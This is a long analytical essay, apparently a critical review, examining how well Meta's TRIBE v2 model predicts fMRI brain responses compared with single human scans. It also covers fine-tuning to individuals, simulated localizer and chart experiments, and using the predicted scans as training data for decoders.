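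Resnick and colleagues also argue that where people legitimately disagree, researchers should score a classifier against one rater at a time and average the scores, rather than score it against the combined answer. Under the simple model of a recording used here, this would not change the result. TRIBE v2's prediction should correlate with a single recording at about 0.09, still about twice the 0.045 expected for another person's recording. The prediction would still do as well as the average of between four and five people's recordings.

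In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked language models what percentage of a group, such as women, would find an online comment toxic. One model's estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's judgments. Their explanation also applies to brain scans. One person's judgment is an unbiased estimate of the group's average, but its variance is the variance between people. The model's estimate is biased but varies little. It is more accurate on average than one person's judgment whenever its squared bias plus its variance is smaller than the variance between people. Averaging more people's judgments shrinks their error towards zero, but the model's bias remains, so the average of a large enough group is always more accurate than the model.

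Adding more models doesn't help much if they share a bias. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) compared a panel of 32 language models with the spread of human answers on three reasoning tasks. By squared error, the panel was worth between 2.3 and 3.8 people, and the paper estimates that even an unlimited number of similar models would be worth no more than four. The figure depends on the measure, since the same panel was worth between 4.2 and 6.5 people when judged by how varied its errors were. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) uses another definition for opinion surveys, based on how many simulated answers a researcher can use before the stated uncertainty becomes misleading.

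"Worth five people" also means something different in each field. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide for researchers who collect word ratings, points out that the number of raters a study needs depends on how well they agree. Trott's average participant correlated with the published concreteness ratings at 0.67. At that level of agreement, an average of five people would correlate with the true average at about 0.90, while an average of five Human Connectome Project recordings reaches only 0.44. So the small-group averages GPT-4 was compared with were already quite accurate, but those used for TRIBE v2 were still mostly noise.

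### Would a simpler model also win?

If much simpler models also beat the median person's recording, we learn little about TRIBE v2 in particular from the comparison. Meta included one simpler model, a linear model shown as a red bar in Figure 3 of the paper.

The linear model is a fair rival to TRIBE v2. It starts from the same embeddings and lacks only the transformer. Both models were trained under the same conditions, except that d'Ascoli and colleagues allowed the linear model up to 30 passes through the training data instead of 15 because it learned more slowly. It is also a fairly strong rival because, although its own steps are all linear, its embeddings come from frozen AI models that can already recognise faces, voices and sentences.

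The red bar's position among the dots is therefore at least as informative as the green bar's. If the red bar is above the middle dot, good embeddings and training on several people are enough to beat a typical scan, and the transformer only adds to the margin. If it is below, the model needs the transformer to beat a typical scan. D'Ascoli and colleagues don't discuss this. In the text, they don't report the linear model's group score on any of the four datasets or how many people it beat.

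TRIBE v1 lost about a quarter of its score without its transformer, which suggests that the linear model probably beats a single scan on the Human Connectome Project data. If the proportional loss were the same here, a model without a transformer would score about 0.30, well above the median person's 0.2. It would match the typical response about as well as the average of a little over two people's scans. This estimate is rough because TRIBE v1's scores were for people it had trained on.

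*RABBiT* also suggests that a model doesn't need TRIBE v2's size. Its speech model is about 80 times smaller than TRIBE v2 and was trained on data from six people watching *Friends*. Its developers tested both models on 324 listeners from Narratives and Le Petit Prince, using the same kind of group score as Meta, and the smaller model predicted the average response better in auditory and language regions. It is still a sophisticated model, with a transformer and a speech network adjusted to brain data.

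A more revealing baseline would use no AI. A researcher could measure the loudness of the soundtrack and the brightness of the picture at every second, delay and smooth both to imitate the blood response, and use the 25 training participants to find how strongly each vertex follows them. Those fixed weights would then predict the response to any new film. If these predictions matched the typical response better than the median person's scan did, beating a scan would not show that a model captures much about how the brain works.

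A model based only on loudness and brightness would probably struggle to beat a single scan over the whole cortex. If it predicted the average response in only a quarter of the cortex, it would have to score 0.8 there to bring the overall mean up to 0.2. It might come closer within the auditory cortex alone, but a single scan also matches the average better there. *RABBiT* reports that the correlation between one listener and the average of the others held up fairly well in early auditory regions and dropped substantially in higher language regions. A single scan is thus easiest to beat in the regions where loudness is least useful for prediction. Separate scores for each region, for people and for every rival model, would be more useful than one mean over the brain.

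### Why is the lead largest in the Human Connectome Project?

D'Ascoli and colleagues link the wide gap in this dataset to the 7-tesla scanner and the number of times each stimulus was repeated. The Decoder mentions only the scanner. The scanner and the repetitions affect the comparison quite differently.

The repetitions are mainly different people watching the same film, so more repetitions means a larger group. A larger group gives a cleaner average, which raises the model's score and each person's score by nearly the same factor. By the earlier estimates, the model should score 0.22 and the typical person 0.11 with eight people per film, and 0.40 and 0.20 with 176. The gap grows from 0.11 to 0.20, but the model scores about twice as high in both cases.

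A better scanner raises a single person's score more than the model's. If less noise raised r from 0.045 to 0.08, then with 176 people the typical person's score would rise from 0.20 to 0.27, and the model's only from 0.40 to 0.41. The model's score would then be about 1.5 times the person's instead of twice, and its prediction would be about as good as the average of between two and three people's recordings. So the 7-tesla scanner by itself should have reduced the model's lead.

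Group size better explains the gap if "gap" means the difference between two heights on the chart, because group sizes range from eight or nine people per film in the Naturalistic Neuroimaging Database to 176 in the Human Connectome Project. The two speech datasets fall in between, with about 30 people for each of the seven Narratives stories that *RABBiT* used and 49 for the English audiobook of Le Petit Prince.

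The paper gives the ratio only for the Human Connectome Project, so it is hard to tell whether the ratio is largest there. If it is, group size can't explain why. The model may predict these films better than spoken stories, because most of its training data came from people watching television and films with dialogue. Or the recordings may be noisier than the scanner's strength suggests, since the voxels were small.

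Meta could separate these explanations without new scans. Repeating the comparison with random groups of eight Human Connectome Project viewers would show how much of the gap comes from group size. Comparing those results with results from the Naturalistic Neuroimaging Database, where about that many people watched each film, would come closer to isolating the effect of the scanner and the choice of film.

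### People as the yardstick

*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard test for models of the brain, which a model passes if it differs from a brain no more than one person's brain differs from another's. The name comes from Alan Turing's test, which a machine passes if people can't tell its conversation from a human's. The researcher picks a measure of similarity, applies it to every pair of people and to every pairing of the model with a person, and tests whether the two sets of results could come from the same distribution. A complete model must also behave like a person, but TRIBE v2 has no behaviour to test, so it could at most take the part about brain activity.

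The argument for the proposal is that researchers haven't agreed on when a model is good enough. They usually report how far a model falls short of a noise ceiling, calculated from repeated recordings of the same people, and put comparisons between brains in the supplement. Feather and colleagues find that this can make old benchmarks look harder than they are. On some standard vision tests, models already predict a brain about 90 percent as well as another brain does. They conclude that researchers would learn more from new benchmarks for vision than from small gains on these old ones. In other areas, including hearing and language, models still fall clearly short.

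One objection is that the test is too lenient when recordings are noisy or stimuli are few, because the measured similarity between brains is then low and many models will pass. Feather and colleagues reply that this is a fault of the dataset, and that researchers should check whether the similarity between brains keeps rising as they collect more data. That is reasonable advice, but it means that a model may pass on a particular dataset more because the data are poor than because the model is good. Another objection is that researchers will tune their models to the test. The reply is that the test isn't tied to any one measure of similarity, and that scores on existing measures have tended to level off or even fall. However, a model can pass with one measure and fail with another.

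Read literally, the proposed definition also excludes a model that is clearly closer to people than they are to one another, because it requires the two sets of results to be alike. Yet Feather and colleagues expect some models to resemble a person's brain more than another person's brain does, because the model represents an implicit "average" brain. They cite Trott's work on language models as a parallel.

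Unlike this test, Meta's comparison uses the group average instead of pairs of people and doesn't correct for noise. The noise correction matters more, because it removes TRIBE v2's main advantage, which is that its prediction isn't noisy while a person's recording is. Feather and colleagues make this correction by adjusting both sets of scores to estimate what they would be with unlimited repetitions.

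The two invented groups of viewers from earlier show how much this could change. In both groups, shared signal makes up 5 percent of the variance in a recording, but the individual response makes up 5 percent in group A and 45 percent in group B. With noise and spontaneous activity removed, two people in group A would correlate at 0.50, and a prediction as good as TRIBE v2's would correlate with each of them at 0.30. In group B, the same figures would be 0.10 and 0.13. The prediction would therefore match a person's response less well than another person's response does in group A, but slightly better in group B, even though the uncorrected scores are the same in both groups.

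In general, the model beats a single scan after correction if the shared signal makes up less than about 18 percent of the response that a person repeats across viewings. With r at 0.045, this means that one person's responses to two viewings must correlate at more than about 0.26. The montage of short clips at the end of every Human Connectome Project film run would give a first estimate of that correlation.

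## How well does the model predict one particular person?

Without extra training, TRIBE v2 predicts a person's own recording poorly. By the earlier estimates for the Human Connectome Project, a prediction that scores 0.40 against the group average would score about 0.09 against a typical viewer's recording. Noise explains much of the drop, since even a perfect prediction of the shared signal would score only 0.21 against the same recording. Any model that captures some of the shared signal would predict group averages better than individual responses, as d'Ascoli and colleagues note of TRIBE v2.

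The model also misses whatever sets one viewer apart, because it makes the same prediction for everyone. *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay* (2026) describes an attempt to measure how much viewers' responses to online videos differ. The released version of TRIBE v2 could not do this, because its predictions for the four Algonauts participants were bit-for-bit identical. The researchers instead fitted a separate linear model to each person's scans. These models reached a mean correlation of about 0.15 on episodes of *Friends* left out of the fitting.

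The lack of personal detail also matters when researchers use the predictions as extra training data. *Boosting Brain-to-Image Decoding with TRIBE v2 Data Augmentation* added these synthetic scans to the real ones used to train image decoders. For some people, the synthetic scans helped across a wide range of settings when real scans were scarce, while for others the benefit levelled off after fewer synthetic scans. The researchers expected this, since the synthetic responses aren't specific to anyone.

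### Fine-tuning on half of each person's data

To adapt the model to individuals, d'Ascoli and colleagues fine-tuned it on half of each new person's recordings, up to an hour, and tested it on the other half. The fine-tuning half averaged about 14 minutes per person for Narratives, 30 for the Human Connectome Project, 48 for Le Petit Prince and 56 for the Naturalistic Neuroimaging Database, as calculated here from the dataset totals.

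The researchers gave each new person their own final layer, which started as a copy of the shared "unseen subject" layer. A full layer has 23.6 million weights, so full layers for the 321 Narratives listeners would have needed 7.6 billion. The researchers therefore split the layer into two smaller parts and gave each person only one of them, with about 2.6 million weights. They then made a single pass through the fine-tuning data, adjusting both the transformer and the new layers.

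Fine-tuning raised the scores significantly in all four datasets. The fine-tuned model also scored two to four times as high as a linear model trained from scratch on each person. The paper plots individual and mean scores, separately for speech and video, for four models: the linear model and TRIBE v2, both without any data from the new person, the linear model trained from scratch, and TRIBE v2 after fine-tuning. The text doesn't include the scores or the size of the gain from fine-tuning.

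That gain could be small. With 176 people, an average improvement of 0.005 would be highly statistically significant if the standard deviation between people were 0.01. A fourfold lead over the linear model could also be modest in absolute terms, for example if the fine-tuned model scored 0.12 and the linear model 0.03.

The linear model was also at a large disadvantage because it had under an hour of data, while TRIBE v2 had already learned from 451.6 hours. It may have been weak even for a model with so little data, because d'Ascoli and colleagues apparently trained it without a penalty on large weights, which ridge regression, the standard method, uses to avoid fitting noise. They did stop training early, which serves a similar purpose. The linear model improved when they trained it on several people, so part of TRIBE v2's lead comes from other people's data and not from its transformer.

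*RABBiT*, the smaller speech model, gives a closer look at how much a short scan can add. Its developers adapted the model to between 5 and 40 minutes of data from each of 19 people who had listened to a 56-minute story, then tested it on the last 10 minutes of the story. The table shows how the scores in auditory and language regions changed relative to the prediction with no personal data. The linear models are ridge regressions fitted to the same minutes, using two different layers of an off-the-shelf speech model.

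| Data from the listener | 5 min | 10 min | 20 min | 30 min | 40 min |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *RABBiT*, adapted | +21% | +31% | +48% | +52% | +56% |
| Linear model, layer 8 | −9% | +4% | +30% | +43% | +47% |
| Linear model, layer 12 | −30% | −9% | +6% | +19% | +26% |

With five minutes of data, a linear model built from scratch did worse than a prediction that used nothing from the listener. A model can therefore beat such a linear model by a large margin without any data from that person. The choice of layer also nearly doubled the linear model's gain at 40 minutes.

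*RABBiT* does well with little data because adapting it to a person changes only about 115,000 numbers. It splits each region's response into a part shared by everyone and a small personal correction. When the developers replaced this split with an ordinary final layer, adapting the model with five minutes of data made its predictions worse. They did not run a comparable test on fine-tuned TRIBE v2.

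### The person or the scanner?

Fine-tuning could raise a person's score without the model learning anything specific to that person. The four test datasets came from different scanners and from laboratories that processed their data differently. If the model learned, for example, that the signal in one dataset peaks slightly later than in the training data, it would predict everyone in that dataset better. It could also adapt to the material. Both halves of a person's Le Petit Prince data were recorded with the same audiobook, so the model can learn from the first half how listeners respond to that kind of story and narration.

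D'Ascoli and colleagues write in the main text that they fine-tuned the model "on each subject", but their methods section describes a single block with a layer for every person in the new study. This suggests that they fine-tuned on all of a study's participants together. If so, the transformer learned from about 89 hours of Human Connectome Project recordings rather than from one viewer's half hour.

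A simple control to separate the two explanations would be to fine-tune the model on one person and test it on another from the same dataset. Suppose the original model scores 0.09 on Ben's held-out recording, a version fine-tuned on Anna scores 0.11, and a version fine-tuned on Ben scores 0.12. Two thirds of the improvement would then not be specific to Ben. If Anna's version scored no better than the original, the whole improvement would seem to be specific to him.

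One such pair would be a poor guide, because Anna's version contains her own peculiarities and some of the noise in her recordings, which make it worse at predicting Ben. Averaging the predictions of many other people's versions would largely remove this problem. If the participants did share a transformer, researchers could run this test without further training by predicting Ben's response through other people's final layers. D'Ascoli and colleagues report no such control.

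*RABBiT* offers some indirect evidence that adaptation captures real individual differences. Ten minutes of data helped most in higher-order language regions, where the largest improvements in score were 30 to 90 percent. An earlier analysis had already identified these as the regions where listeners differ most, because each listener's correlation with the group average fell sharply there when the average excluded that listener.

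However, pure noise would also produce such a fall, since any recording correlates with an average that contains it. The improvement after adaptation is better evidence, because a model can't learn to predict random noise. But some of the improvement could come from adapting to the story, the narrator or the scanner, and a percentage gain looks larger when the starting score is low.

### Using a person's recent signal

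Another way to personalise a prediction is to give the model the most recent few seconds of the person's recording. Xu and colleagues tested this on 154 people from the Human Connectome Project, 10 from BOLD Moments and the four from Algonauts. They trained the models on some people and predicted the responses of others without fine-tuning. Three models used only the stimulus, and five also received the person's eight most recent measurements.

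The test was easier than Meta's in one respect, because the new people had watched mostly the same material as the people in the training set. The overlap was 100 percent in two datasets and 90 percent in Algonauts, so a model could do well by learning the average response to each scene. The study also retrained its version of TRIBE v2 from scratch on each dataset, so the scores are weak evidence about the model that Meta released.

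Features from pretrained AI models generally predicted brain responses better than raw pixels did. On the Human Connectome Project films, they raised the score of a linear model by 35 percent and that of the retrained TRIBE v2 by 13 percent. For MIRAGE, another transformer-based model, they added 0.084 to the correlation on Algonauts but only 0.007 on the Human Connectome Project. This may be because the Human Connectome Project has just 49 minutes of film, compared with 63 hours for Algonauts. All 49 minutes are in the training set, so pixels may be enough to recognise a scene.

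Whether a complex model helped depended on its inputs. With only the stimulus, MIRAGE was within about 1 percent of the linear model on the Human Connectome Project and clearly better on the other two datasets. When the models also received the person's recent signal, a linear model generally beat the more complex ones, including two neural networks of the same size.

The recent signal helped most in regions where people respond less alike. In one test on Human Connectome Project data, the models received eight seconds of real recording, predicted the next 32 seconds, and then received new data. Adding the recent signal raised the linear model's correlation by about 0.044 in the frontoparietal control network and 0.042 in the default network, which is active when people daydream or follow a story. The gain in the visual network was 0.023.

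But a recent signal mostly helps predict the person's next brain activity, and doesn't show how that person tends to respond to faces or music. When fresh data arrived at least every four measurements, a linear model that ignored the film did almost as well as one that used it. The benefit of fresh data faded over longer intervals. The method also requires the person to be in the scanner, so it can't replace a scan.

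In the Human Connectome Project data, ranking 1,000 brain regions by the accuracy of the stimulus-only linear model gives almost the same order as ranking them by how consistently viewers responded, with a rank correlation of 0.989. The correlation was 0.96 for Algonauts and 0.87 for BOLD Moments.

### Studying a few people at length

To understand individual brains, researchers often scan a few people for many hours and analyse each one separately, an approach called precision mapping. Averaging one person's repeated recordings keeps the individual response that averaging across people loses.

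The better approach for estimating someone's response to a film depends on how much responses differ between people. The earlier formula for an average of n people also works for n viewings by one person if r is replaced with the correlation between two viewings. The next table applies it to the two invented groups. Shared signal makes up 5 percent of each recording in both groups, while individual response makes up 5 percent in group A and 45 percent in group B.

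| Estimate of one person's repeatable response | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of four viewings by that person | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| Average of one viewing each by an unlimited number of other people | 0.71 | 0.32 |

In group B, four recordings of the person predict their response far better than any number of recordings of other people. In group A, the person would have to watch the film nine times for their own recordings to predict their response as well as the others' average does, and by then they would probably be responding differently.

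A hybrid approach uses other people's data but translates it into the individual's own brain layout. Hyperalignment, which James Haxby and colleagues introduced in 2011, does this with a rotation. Let Xᵢ be person i's recording, with a row for every second and a column for every vertex, and let M be a common template built from everyone. Hyperalignment looks for the rotation Rᵢ that makes XᵢRᵢ as close as possible to M. Running the rotation backwards turns a predicted group response into a prediction for that person:

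predicted response of person i = M̂Rᵢᵀ

where M̂ is the predicted response in the common template. If someone's face-responsive patch lies a few vertices further forward than usual, the rotation moves the predicted response to the right place. It can't add a reaction that nobody else has, such as the burgled viewer's fear of a slamming door. d'Ascoli and colleagues count it as an advantage of TRIBE v2 that, unlike hyperalignment, it doesn't need people to have watched the same film.

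*The Wisdom of a Crowd of Brains* (Beliy, Wasserman and colleagues, 2024, revised May 2026) describes a model that also doesn't require shared material. The model predicts responses to photographs. It represents every voxel in every brain with a list of 256 numbers that captures what the voxel responds to, and uses the same network for everything else. It can therefore learn that a voxel in one brain behaves like a voxel in a different place in another brain.

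The researchers trained the model on eight people who had each seen about 9,000 different photographs in a 7-tesla scanner. Training on everyone together improved the predictions for each person, by about 7 percent for the person easiest to predict and 15 percent for the person hardest to predict. To add a new person, they kept the network fixed and learned only the lists for that person's voxels. With 100 photographs, this worked better than a model trained from scratch on all 9,000.

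This experiment partly avoids the problem with Meta's fine-tuning. The new person was scanned on the same machine as the six people in the initial training, so the 100 photographs mainly taught the model how that person's voxels respond, rather than how the scanner behaves. The study also shows how much anatomical alignment can miss. When Beliy and colleagues grouped voxels by what they respond to, such as food or faces, more than half of the locations in each group differed between two people, even after both brains were aligned to a standard surface.

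### What large groups add

A few volunteers can't show how common a response is. If one person in 10 reacts to a scene in an unusual way, a sample of four has a 66 percent chance of including no such person. A sample of 176 would include about 18. Researchers also need large groups to measure how much healthy people differ, and to test whether a difference in brain responses is associated with age, personality or illness.

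Adding people to a model's training data doesn't always improve it, though. When *RABBiT* added six podcast listeners and 63 hours of recordings to the data from the six *Friends* viewers, the model's mean correlation on four new stories fell from 0.117 to 0.108. The paper tentatively attributes the drop to differences between the datasets. Beliy and colleagues' results suggest that a model can benefit from other people's data if it has a good way to represent how each brain differs.

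### Patients

A doctor usually wants to know how a patient differs from other people. d'Ascoli and colleagues trained and tested TRIBE v2 on healthy volunteers and describe modelling disease as a future goal. One way to look for these differences would be to subtract the model's prediction from a patient's recording and examine what remains.

At the current level of accuracy, subtracting TRIBE v2's prediction would remove only about 0.8 percent of the variance in a typical recording, even if the prediction were scaled ideally. By the earlier estimates, shared signal makes up 4.5 percent of that variance, and the model accounts for about 18 percent of the shared signal. The other 99.2 percent would still contain most of the normal response to the film, along with noise, wandering thoughts and any effect of the illness. Repeated scans of the patient could show which departures recur.

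A doctor would also need to know how much healthy people vary, but TRIBE v2 predicts only a typical response. Suppose the typical response to the slamming door is 0.8 at some vertex and a patient's is reliably 1.5. If the standard deviation among healthy people is 0.6, the patient is an unremarkable 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, but if it is 0.2, the patient is 3.5 standard deviations above, which is very unusual. Estimating that standard deviation requires recordings of many healthy people.

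Fine-tuning on the patient would improve the prediction but could hide the abnormality, because the model would learn the abnormal response as that person's normal. Such a model might be more useful for tracking change, for example by comparing a scan after treatment with a prediction based on earlier scans. A comparison with healthy people would need volunteers scanned on the hospital's own machine, because a difference between scanners could otherwise look like a symptom.

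## Can the predictions stand in for scans in new experiments?

In the summary at the top of its announcement, Meta claimed that researchers could test theories without human subjects. Further down, the company wrote that they could do so without using human subjects "in every experiment", which leaves room for scans in some of them. In the paper, d'Ascoli and colleagues suggest a narrower use. Because the model predicts group averages better than individual responses, they think it "could readily be used for piloting naturalistic studies", which use films or stories.

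A researcher choosing between ten film clips might first run a pilot, a small trial that scans two or three people to find out which clip best activates the region of interest. By the earlier estimates, TRIBE v2's prediction of the average response to a film is about as good as four or five people's scans, so it could plausibly replace this pilot. It couldn't replace a pilot meant to check that the scanner settings work or that participants understand the instructions.

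### Simulated localizer experiments

Most brain-imaging experiments use tightly controlled stimuli rather than films, and compare the responses, for example to faces and to places. To test whether TRIBE v2 works for such experiments, d'Ascoli and colleagues simulated several from the Individual Brain Charting dataset, for which volunteers did a set of classic tasks in a scanner. The tasks are mostly functional localizers, short experiments that find the part of the brain that responds to a particular type of input.

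The simulated vision experiments worked as follows:

1. Turn each of the original pictures into a one-second static video. Show these to the model in random order, one every eight seconds, in the mode for unseen people.
2. At each vertex, take the predicted response five seconds after a picture appears, when the response peaks.
3. Subtract the average response to the other categories of picture. For faces, the result is a map of where the model predicts a stronger response to faces than to everything else.
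4. Average the map within each of 360 parcels of cortex, and correlate it with the map from the real volunteers.

This correlation is calculated across brain locations, whereas the group score is calculated over time. A high correlation means that the model predicts the effect in the right regions.

The predicted maps picked out the expected region in all four cases: the fusiform face area for faces, the parahippocampal place area for places, the extrastriate body area for bodies and the visual word-form area for written characters. The match with the real maps was statistically significant, though the paper gives the size of the correlations only in its charts. The subtraction makes this more impressive, because a model that merely predicted activity in the visual cortex whenever a picture appeared would produce a blank map. (A figure caption describes a more elaborate statistical model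 in place of the simple subtraction, so it isn't certain which method produced the maps.)

The researchers also simulated five language comparisons.

| Comparison | What the model received | Where it predicted the stronger response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speech and other parts of a film | Film segments with and without speech | Auditory association cortex and, less strongly, other language areas |
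| Speech and natural sounds | Sound clips eight seconds apart | The same areas |
| Emotional and physical pain | Sentences read by a synthetic voice | Temporo-parietal junction and middle temporal gyrus |
| Sentences and lists of words | The same | Mostly the left hemisphere, including regions linked to meaning |
| Complex and simple sentences | The same | Mostly the left hemisphere, including Broca's area, which is linked to grammar |

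d'Ascoli and colleagues report that these predictions agree with the real results, but some of the simulations differed considerably from the originals. The film used in the first comparison wasn't available, so the researchers took segments from the Algonauts data, which is also part of the model's training material. They translated the French sentences into English. In the task behind the last two comparisons, the volunteers read words flashed on a screen, while the model "heard" them.

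Neuroscientists already knew the results of all these experiments, and the face area is one of the best-established findings in the field. The frozen video model can distinguish faces from buildings, and the training participants spent many hours watching faces. Success here is therefore weak evidence that TRIBE v2 would correctly predict the result of a subtler comparison when nobody knows that result.

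### Motion, position and pitch

Other well-established findings concern how the brain arranges information. Neighbouring points in the early visual cortex respond to neighbouring points in the field of view, and each hemisphere responds to the opposite side. Neighbouring points in the primary auditory cortex respond to similar pitches. MT+, a small region towards the back and side of the brain, responds strongly to movement. In *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model*, Strawa (2026) tested whether TRIBE v2 reproduces these patterns.

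Strawa wrote down predictions before running the model, then gave it the stimuli that researchers use to map real brains: rotating checkerboard wedges, expanding rings, patterns flickering on one side of the screen, moving and static dots, and tones sweeping from 175 hertz to 5.6 kilohertz. Strawa also ran the analysis on an artificial model with known maps built in, to check that the analysis could find them, and on another with no maps of position or pitch, to check for false positives.

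| Test | Artificial model with maps | TRIBE v2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stronger response to the opposite side of the screen (effect size) | 2.73 | 0.05 |
| Correlation with the human map of visual angle | 0.997 | −0.02 |
| Visual vertices assigned to the correct side (chance is 50%) | 100% | 61% |
| Correlation of preferred pitch with position along the auditory cortex (−1 is a perfect map) | −0.99 | −0.07 |
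| Spread of preferred pitch | 2.0 octaves | 0.14 octaves |
| Stronger response in MT+ to moving than to static dots (effect size) | 3.95 | 4.31 |

The motion result was spatially precise as well as strong. MT+ covers 0.42 percent of the cortex but contained 22 percent of the most motion-selective 1 percent of vertices. That is about 45 of the top 205 vertices (calculated here from the percentages), compared with about one expected by chance.

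The model probably failed to reproduce the map of visual position because it averages its video features over the whole picture. Suppose a picture has four patches, with a checkerboard in the two on the left. If a checkerboard patch gets a value of 1 and an empty patch gets 0, the average is 0.5. Moving the checkerboard to the right leaves the average at 0.5, so the rest of the network receives the same input for both pictures. d'Ascoli and colleagues averaged over the patches to keep the data manageable.

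A little information about position may still get through, since the real patch values are more complicated than 0 and 1. The predicted responses rose and fell in time with the rotating wedge, though they didn't form a map of its position. An apparent map of distance from the centre of gaze was absent with the standard rings but appeared when Strawa changed their size or layout, with correlations of 0.44 to 0.76. Strawa suspects that the model was responding to overall properties of the picture that change with the rings, such as their width, but could not rule out a weak map.

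The missing pitch map is harder to explain, because TRIBE v2 doesn't average its sound features over pitch. The training material was mostly speech and film sound, which may not have taught the network to separate pure tones. It's also possible that the frozen speech model doesn't provide the necessary information, or that the trained network loses it. The map was still missing when Strawa adjusted the tones to sound equally loud. But the test wasn't very sensitive, because only about 45 of the model's vertices are in the primary auditory cortex.

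Averaging across people doesn't explain either failure, because Strawa compared the predictions with maps that are also typical of groups. Strawa didn't directly test the explanation for vision, which would require changing and retraining the model.

In one control, Strawa removed the silent soundtrack from the videos, and the share of top motion vertices inside MT+ fell from 22 to 10.7 percent, which is still about 25 times the chance level. The drop matters for anyone using the model, because it means a detail no human viewer would notice can halve a result.

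### Predicting responses to charts

The localizers and the audit used textbook findings. In *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?*, Nasirzadeh Orang and While (2026) tested TRIBE v2 on a more obscure study. In 2018, Walden and colleagues scanned 20 people while they answered questions about bubble charts, which show each data point as a separate circle, and surface charts, which show the data as a three-dimensional landscape. Nasirzadeh Orang and While obtained the original charts, turned each into a three-second silent video and ran the videos through TRIBE v2. The charts made up 60 matched pairs in colour and 60 in grayscale.

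Walden and colleagues had reported 14 places on the cortex where one type of chart produced a stronger response than the other. For each, Nasirzadeh Orang and While checked whether the model predicted a stronger response to the same type. It did for 7 of the 9 places that responded more strongly to colour charts and 4 of the 5 that responded more strongly to grayscale ones, or 11 of 14 in total.

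Tossing a coin for each of the 14 places would give about 7 matches on average, and 11 or more about 3 percent of the time. The paper doesn't include this calculation or the tallies below. The calculation assumes that the results are independent, but they aren't. Three of the areas appear in both experiments, and two of the places are the same area in the left and right hemispheres. If the model gets one of these areas right once, it is likely to get it right again, so luck could produce 11 matches more often than 3 percent of the time.

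The 14 directions also follow a simple pattern. Twelve of them fit the rule that surface charts produce the stronger response in the fusiform and lateral occipital areas, and bubble charts do everywhere else. That rule was derived from the results, so comparing its score with the model's isn't fair. But it shows that 14 directions aren't enough to distinguish a detailed model of the brain from a rough rule about which areas respond more strongly to surface charts.

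The model matched 7 of the 8 results in visual areas and 4 of the 6 elsewhere. Outside the visual areas, most of the predicted differences were only 0.01 to 0.02, while predictions for an ordinary video range from about −0.35 to 0.54. This may be partly because the participants had a question to answer and the model didn't. TRIBE v2 takes in language through sound, so there is no straightforward way to give it a written question. It had also trained on moving pictures, which included nothing like a chart that stays still for three seconds.

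Nasirzadeh Orang and While compared only the directions of the differences because their sizes aren't comparable. The human results were z-scores, which depend on how much the 20 participants differed, and the model produces nothing equivalent. Their test also covered only places where Walden and colleagues had found a difference. A model that predicted large differences across the rest of the cortex, where the participants showed none, would have scored just as well.

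Some of the human results could be wrong, since 20 people is a fairly small sample, and a mismatch is not necessarily the model's mistake. But a researcher with only the predictions could not tell which three of the 14 to distrust.

### Predicted scans as extra training data

A good image decoder normally needs thousands of recordings from the same person. To train their decoders, Benchetrit and colleagues ran new photographs through TRIBE v2 and used the predicted responses to supplement the person's real ones rather than replace them.

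The test used four people from each of two datasets, the Natural Scenes Dataset (7 tesla) and BOLD5000 (3 tesla). The decoder received a real recording that it hadn't trained on and ranked all the test pictures by how well they matched it. It succeeded if the right picture was in the top ten. Adding predicted scans to the training data raised the success rate by up to 68 percent relative to training on the same real scans alone.

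Predicted scans helped most when real scans were scarce. The next table shows how much real scan data a simple linear decoder needed alongside predicted scans to match its performance with all the real data.

| Dataset | All real data | Needed for about 90% of full performance | Needed for full performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Scenes Dataset | 10 hours | 5 hours | 7 hours |
| BOLD5000 | 13.3 hours | 1.3 hours | 4 hours |

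The hours include only one showing of each picture because Benchetrit and colleagues discarded the repeats. The gains were smaller for a more powerful decoder, which needed about 90 percent of the real data to reach full performance.

Control experiments confirmed that the predictions contained useful information. Random noise helped less than the predicted scans, and so did predictions paired with the wrong pictures. In a separate test, moderate amounts of predicted data also improved a system that reconstructs the picture itself.

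Beyond a certain number, adding predicted scans stopped helping and could make the decoder worse. The linear decoder did best with roughly four to eight predicted scans for every real one, and the more powerful decoder usually did best with fewer. Benchetrit and colleagues recommend finding the right ratio for each dataset by testing on real scans.

They also tried training on predicted scans alone. The linear decoder then did no better than chance on the Natural Scenes Dataset and slightly better than chance on BOLD5000. The more powerful decoder did slightly better than chance on both datasets. Even this slight success is notable, since the decoders had never received a real scan. But Benchetrit and colleagues warn against concluding that decoding is possible without real data, because the best results still depended on scans of the person in question.

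In this use, errors in the predictions do limited damage. The person's real scans help correct the decoder to match how that person's brain responds, and the researchers test it on other real scans to see whether the predictions helped. A simulated experiment with no human subjects has neither safeguard.

### Low noise and systematic error

TRIBE v2's predictions contain no scanner noise, but that alone doesn't make them better than scans for an experiment. An experiment has to estimate the typical response and also show how sure the researcher can be that the result holds for people in general. The researcher can't judge that without knowing how much people differ.

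Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a region responds more strongly to sad music than to happy music, and TRIBE v2 predicts a difference of 0.2. If the true average difference is 0.2 and its standard deviation across people is 0.5, the effect size (the mean divided by the standard deviation) is 0.4, and the researcher would need to scan about 50 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. If the standard deviation is 1.0, the effect size is 0.2 and they would need to scan about 200. Because the model predicts 0.2 in both cases, the researcher can't tell from its prediction which sample size they need.

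This is a serious limitation even for piloting, because one purpose of a pilot is to work out how many people to scan. The researcher could use a standard deviation from an earlier study, but the model's squared-error training shrinks its predictions towards zero, so the 0.2 is also unreliable as a measure of size.

The released model can't supply the missing variation, because its predictions are identical from run to run and from person to person. Adding random noise to imitate variation would be misleading, because the researcher would choose the amount of noise and therefore the result of the significance test. Fine-tuned copies of the model would differ from one another, but making them requires scanning people.

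A significance test or confidence interval calculated across stimuli measures how consistent the model's predictions are, not whether they match human responses. In the chart study, the model predicted that colour surface charts would produce a stronger response than bubble charts in the left superior parietal lobule, by 0.038. Across the 60 pairs of charts, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.031 to 0.047, well above zero, yet the human participants had responded more strongly to the bubble charts. The model would probably make a similar prediction for other charts of the same kind, so adding more charts would only narrow the interval around what may be the wrong answer.

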